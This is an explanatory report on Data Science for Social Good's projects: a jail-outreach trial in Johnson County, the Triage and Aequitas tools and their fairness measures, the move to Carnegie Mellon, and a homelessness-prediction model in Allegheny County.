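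According to Bauman (2017), the county first reviewed the lists with mental health staff to see whether they were useful. A later fellowship team added police and public health data. By 2019, a new model's top 100 included 82 people who returned to jail within a year. Ranking people by their number of jail bookings in the past year would have found about 73.

### The outreach trial

The county then tested whether contacting people on the list helped. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that enrolled people from May 2019 to January 2020. About 8,000 residents were eligible at any time, all of whom had left jail in the past three years and had some sign of a mental health or substance use problem.

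The researchers randomly assigned each person to an outreach group or a control group. Each month, the county's crisis team got 100 names from the outreach group and tried to reach each person by phone and then at home. Forty names came from the top of the highest-risk fifth, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two fifths. The team didn't know which risk level each name came from. Including different risk levels let the researchers check whether outreach worked better for people at moderate risk, since the needs of those at the highest risk might be too great for a phone call to help.

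The effects were largest among the highest-risk people. The table compares everyone selected for outreach with the control group over the following year, whether or not the crisis team reached them. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if outreach had no effect.

| Highest-risk group | Control group | Change with outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used county mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
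| Entered a county mental health program | 10% | +4.5 points | 0.10 |
| Had an ambulance call | 17% | −2.9 points | 0.37 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

Only the increase in use of mental health services is clear. The drop in days in jail would matter a great deal if it were real, but despite its size it could be due to chance. In the two lower-risk groups, the effects on arrests and jail were small and went in both directions.

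The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the writers' notes to themselves, including a reminder to add the funders. The text reports 3,221 participants, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,523, including 508 in the highest-risk group.

Among people who did return to jail, the model had selected white people at a 50% higher rate than others, which gave white people a better chance of getting help. The researchers found they could remove this disparity without lowering overall precision by using a different cutoff for each group.

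### Did the Kansas work reduce jail bookings?

The outreach may have reduced jail bookings, but the trial doesn't establish the claim on Ghani's website that it "reduced unnecessary jail bookings". The estimated drop was 3.7 points, with a margin of error that runs from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 5. The pandemic made an effect harder to detect, since monthly bookings fell by about 40% and everyone's follow-up year overlapped with it. But even among people who entered the trial before October 2019, the estimated drop of 5.4 points could be due to chance.

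The evidence is better for another Johnson County program, which is easy to confuse with this one but doesn't use the center's model. Since late 2016, jail staff have asked people eight questions about their mental health at booking. From March 2017, county workers contacted residents whose answers suggested severe mental illness, usually within a day of their release.

Batistich, Evans and Phillips (2021), in *Reducing Re-arrests through Light Touch Mental Health Outreach*, compared these residents with people from other counties who left the same jail but couldn't get the outreach. After the outreach began, the share who returned to jail within 60 days fell by 7.8 percentage points more among residents than among the comparison group. The contacts cost about $15 a person. The researchers later published the work in the Journal of Urban Economics as *Reducing the burden of mental illness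 on the criminal justice system* (2025).

An article by Policy Research Associates, a consulting firm, describes both programs and then reports a 23% drop in recidivism, but that figure is for the jail questionnaire. The two programs' results aren't directly comparable, because people in the trial's control group could still get the questionnaire-based outreach, so the trial measured only what the model added to it. Still, reaching people just as they leave jail may matter more than ranking them precisely.

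The county has since tried a similar approach for people at risk of suicide or overdose, and neighboring Douglas County joined a fellowship project on the same problem. Neither county seems to have published results on whether this outreach saves lives.

### Other projects

Data Science for Social Good's other published projects covered a wide range of problems. Some ranked properties at risk of blight or water mains likely to break, which an agency could then inspect or repair. Others tried to identify tenants in New York City who needed help, or high school students who might not graduate on time. One team studied why people in Mexico were abandoning their homes, and another looked for signs of fraud in international development contracts. The Legislative Influence Detector, which Walsh worked on, searched state bills for copied text, and a related project found earmarks in bills before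 Congress.

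## What software did it release, and what moved to Carnegie Mellon?

The center released two main software tools. Triage builds models that rank people by risk and compares the models on past data. Aequitas checks whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Both are free to use. When Ghani left for Carnegie Mellon in 2019, he took the code and a version of the center's name with him, and the fellowship restarted there in 2022. The police license and the joint master's degree stayed in Chicago.

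### How Triage builds a ranked list

The center's projects in policing, health and criminal justice needed much the same modeling work, and Triage let the staff reuse it. The code repository dates from October 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms' *dssg/triage*, so the center built its first lead-poisoning and police models before the repository existed. The center used Triage in a project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, and Ghani's team at Carnegie Mellon later used it in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

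The Los Angeles office had set up a unit to help people who kept returning on minor charges, for instance by arranging social services instead of the usual sentence. *Case Study* (2020), by Kit Rodolfa, Ghani and colleagues, describes a model for choosing the 150 people most likely to return. The *Aequitas* paper very probably covers the same project, since the numbers match, though it doesn't name the city.

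A Triage user starts by defining the group to rank and the outcome to predict. In Los Angeles, the group was about 400,000 people who had had repeated contact with the criminal justice system, and the outcome was another contact within six months. The user then picks a series of past dates. For each date, Triage uses only earlier records to calculate every person's features, such as the number of bookings in the previous year. The Los Angeles project had more than 3,000 features.

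Triage then trains many models and tests each one by temporal validation at each date in the series. Finally, the user compares the models on their top 150 people, the number of cases the partner can handle. One model can be more accurate than another across all 400,000 people but worse for the top 150, the only people the office would contact.

The Los Angeles team tried several hundred models in this way. Of the 150 people the chosen model ranked highest, 109 (73%) returned within six months. Random choice would have given 4.4%, and the city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had been in contact with the system, gave 43%. On newer data, 104 of the model's top 150 (69%) returned.

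Triage can't check whether the dates in a partner's records are right. *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (Vajiac, Frey and colleagues, 2024) describes how this misled the researchers in Allegheny County. Their model seemed to predict homelessness partly from whether the county knew a person's age or had only estimated it. But the county filled in ages whenever people used certain services, overwriting the old entries. Some people's ages were on file only because they had since become homeless and asked for help, so the model was using information from the future.

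### How Aequitas compares groups

The center released Aequitas in May 2018. A data scientist or official uploads a model's decisions, the true outcomes and each person's group, such as race or sex. The software calculates each group's error rates and divides them by those of a reference group. It then marks any of these ratios, called disparities, that fall outside a range the user has chosen. One option is the "80% rule", which accepts disparities from 0.8 to 1.25.

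Suppose the 1,000 people in the earlier invented example belong to two groups, with group A as the reference. The model still flags 100 people, 30 of whom have the bad outcome.

| | Group A | Group B | Disparity (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 730 | 270 | |
| Had the outcome | 30 | 20 | |
| Correctly flagged | 15 | 15 | |
| Missed | 15 | 5 | |
| Wrongly flagged | 35 | 35 | |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 70% | 70% | 1.0 |
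| Share missed, of those with the outcome | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| Share wrongly flagged, of those without the outcome | 5% | 14% | 2.8 |

The model is perfectly fair by the first of the three error rates, because a flag is equally likely to be wrong in either group. The other two disparities are outside the accepted range, but they favor different groups. If flagged people get help, group A has reason to complain, because half of its members who needed help didn't get it. Group B has reason to complain if flagged people are punished, because the model wrongly flags its members almost three times as often as group A's.

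A better model might make fewer mistakes, but it would usually face the same conflict. For any group,

share wrongly flagged = (people with the outcome ÷ people without it) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × recall.

If a model has the same precision and recall for two groups, the group in which the outcome is more common must have a larger share of people wrongly flagged, unless the model makes no wrong flags. Someone therefore has to decide which mistakes matter most.

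People who tried Aequitas before its release complained that it had too many measures and no advice on which to use. In response, the team worked with policymakers on a "fairness tree", a chart of questions that leads to a suitable measure. One of its main questions is whether the action will help people or hurt them. The user should look at the people the model misses if the action helps, and at those it wrongly flags if the action hurts.

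The center tested this approach on a model for an HIV clinic with about 1,600 patients. The clinic could give extra support to about 10% of them, and the model ranked patients by their risk of dropping out of care. Its precision was 24%, compared with about 10% for random choice. *Aequitas* gives the false omission rate, the share of unflagged patients who dropped out, for the model and for rules meant to mimic a clinician's judgment.

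| Group | Clinician's rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| Black patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |

The paper calls the model less biased than the rules. The model was more accurate for all four groups, and the disparity between white and Black patients fell from 1.39 to 1.19. But the disparity between men and women stayed at 1.56.

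### Choosing a measure in Los Angeles

The center's first audit of the Los Angeles model also used the false omission rate, which was 5.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people. The team took this ratio of 1.6 as a sign of bias against Black people.

*Case Study* later explained that the measure doesn't work for such a small program. The office could help only 150 of about 400,000 people, so almost everyone was unflagged, and each group's false omission rate was nearly the same as its overall rate of return. Even a perfect list of 150 people would barely have changed those rates. The 1.6 therefore shows that Black people returned more often than white people, but almost nothing about the model.

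Rodolfa and colleagues instead compared recall, the share of people who returned in each group whom the model had flagged. Recall was tiny for every group because about 17,600 people returned and the list had room for 150, but the ratio between groups still shows who had the better chance of getting help. A rough calculation from the first audit suggests the opposite of that audit's conclusion. The model flagged Black people about twice as often as white people, although Black people returned only 1.6 times as often. If the model's precision was similar for both groups, recall was about a fifth higher for Black people.

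The team could equalize recall by using a different cutoff for each racial or ethnic group. This lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct choices to 106. At least in this case, that is a small loss in return for giving people in each group the same chance of help.

But an audit of this kind treats the recorded outcomes as the truth. Suppose another 20 people in group A of the invented example had the bad outcome, but the model didn't flag them and nobody recorded what happened. The model would have missed 35 of 50 people, or 70%, but Aequitas would still report 50%. In Los Angeles, the records depended on whom the police arrested as well as on what people did. If officers arrest one group more often for the same behavior, the model's recall can differ between groups even when the audit shows it as equal. The audit also can't show whether the social services worked, or worked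 equally well for everyone.

### Guides and upkeep

The center's staff also wrote guides for planning and running projects, including the scoping guide and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Data Science for Social Good*, a set of training materials for fellows. Vajiac and colleagues cite the scoping guide and spent months scoping their project in Allegheny County before building any models.

Carnegie Mellon now maintains Triage, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Triage*. Developers updated its repository in February 2026, and version 6.0.0 is available for download. Aequitas's code had an update in September 2024, but it is unclear how actively anyone was maintaining it in 2026.

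### What moved in 2019 and what stayed

Carnegie Mellon announced Ghani's appointment in August 2019. Prastien (2019) wrote in *Rayid Ghani, Pioneer in Applying AI to Social Issues, Joins Carnegie Mellon* that he would be a Distinguished Career Professor in both the School of Computer Science and Heinz College, the university's school of information systems and public policy. The announcement mentioned the Chicago center only as his previous job and included nothing about the center or any of its staff moving with him.

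The center's name moved to Carnegie Mellon in altered form, as the Data Science and Public Policy Lab (2023), which belonged to both the Machine Learning Department and Heinz College. The lab's home page still carried news of the police system's launch in Charlotte and described its project managers in the same words the center had used. On his website, Ghani now calls his group the Data Science for Social Good Lab.

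The code repositories also moved to the Carnegie Mellon group. They include the center's original police code, even though the University of Chicago had granted the commercial license for the police system.

The fellowship took longer to move to Carnegie Mellon. Its last Chicago summer was 2018, the year before Ghani left, and the 2019 fellows worked at Imperial College London and in a program run by the University of Warwick and the Alan Turing Institute. Data Science for Social Good Fellowship's *Projects* (2022) lists nothing for 2020 or 2021, when the program said it had paused for the pandemic. The fellowship returned in 2022 at Carnegie Mellon with six projects, including one on damaged roofs in Baltimore and one on routing calls to the national suicide prevention line. The list has no later projects, though Ghani still leads the program, according to his website.

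There is no full list of where the staff went. Rodolfa is the clearest example of someone who moved to Carnegie Mellon. He co-wrote *Aequitas* at the Chicago center, later published with Ghani from Carnegie Mellon, and was at Stanford by 2024. The 2020 lead study still listed Potash and Walsh at the University of Chicago. The Carnegie Mellon lab's home page described Haynes as a former associate director, so she had probably stayed behind or left by then. De Unánue was a mentor in the 2022 fellowship, but mentors don't necessarily work for the university.

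It is also unclear whether the Chicago center ever formally closed, as the university doesn't seem to have announced a closure. The center probably stopped working as a separate group, since it had lost its director and code, and its name was in use elsewhere. Some ties to Chicago remained. Ghani's *Projects, Programs, and Open Source Tools* lists a child welfare project with Chapin Hall, a research center at the University of Chicago, alongside the continuing work in Kansas.

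### Predicting homelessness in Allegheny County

One of the 2022 fellowship projects became a long-term partnership with the human services department of Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Tenants facing eviction there can call a helpline to ask for help with rent. The county puts eligible callers on a waiting list and takes them in order, so many lose their homes before their turn comes. In each group of tenants the researchers studied, about 75 became homeless within a year, and about 50 of those had not applied for help.

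The team built a model to find these people in advance. It took tenants who had a recent eviction case and weren't already homeless, and ranked them by their risk of using homelessness services, such as a shelter, in the next 12 months. The county could help 100 people a month, so the researchers compared more than 5,000 versions of the model on the 100 tenants each version ranked highest. The averages below leave out the pandemic period, when a ban on evictions kept the number of cases low.

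| How the 100 tenants are chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20% | 22% |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 22% |
| Most recently homeless first | 15% | 17% |
| Longest wait since an eviction order | 3% | 3% |
| At random | 2% | 2% |

The researchers used the longest wait as a stand-in for the county's waiting list. Both models did far better than this, and so did sorting tenants by how recently they had been homeless. Of the people who became homeless without having asked for help, the random forest's list included 28% and the simple sort's included 23%. With about 50 such people in each group, machine learning gained two or three people per list. The county could get most of the benefit by contacting tenants who had been homeless before, without waiting for them to call.

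As in Los Angeles, the team compared recall across groups. About 60% of the tenants who became homeless were Black, compared with 14% of the county's population. The researchers wanted recall to be higher for Black people to help close this gap. Recall for Black people was 1.34 times the rate for white people with the random forest and 1.14 times with logistic regression. Recall for women was slightly lower than for men, at 0.90 times the men's rate with the random forest and 0.87 times with logistic regression.

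To check the model on new cases, the team made a list of 100 people in September 2022 and left the county's usual process unchanged. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, about as many as the tests on past data had suggested. Only 12 of the 100 had received rental assistance. Another 17 became homeless without having asked for or received help.

The outcome records missed anyone who slept in a car or on a friend's sofa and never used a service. The researchers thought this was a small problem in Pittsburgh, where cold winters drive most homeless people into shelters at some point. On the day of one county count, 83% of homeless people were in shelters.

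A more serious problem is that the model is poor at finding people who will become homeless for the first time. About half of those who became homeless had never been homeless before, and the random forest identified only 4% of them, compared with 55% of those with a history of homelessness. The existing program mostly helps tenants without such a history, who made up more than 80% of recipients in one period. If the county gave the money to the model's top 100 instead, much of it would go to tenants who have been homeless before.

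This would prevent more homelessness only if rental assistance works for those tenants, and county officials have doubts. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention* that "very high risk folks" probably need more than money. Many of them are in the mental health crisis system, but families with children can often avoid homelessness with financial help alone.

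Earlier studies suggest that such payments can work. Vajiac and colleagues cite research in Chicago that found callers were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months if money was available when they called. But these people had all asked for help, and the Allegheny model is meant to reach people who don't.

The researchers therefore planned a randomized trial. One design would take one group of eligible people chosen by the waiting list and another chosen by the model, then randomly assign assistance within each group. Comparing the unassisted people in the two groups would show which method was better at finding those at risk, and comparing people with and without assistance would show whether the money helped. This design would deny assistance to some tenants who would otherwise have received it, so the team also considered using days when funds happened to run out, as the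 Chicago study had.

In 2024 the trial was still being planned. By May 2026, Ghani's website said a randomized trial was evaluating the system, but no results seem to be public. Katy Collins, the department's chief analytics officer, told Data-Smart City Solutions that many people who received assistance in a pilot were still housed. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence, because even among the 100 tenants the model ranked highest, about 80 didn't use homelessness services within a year.
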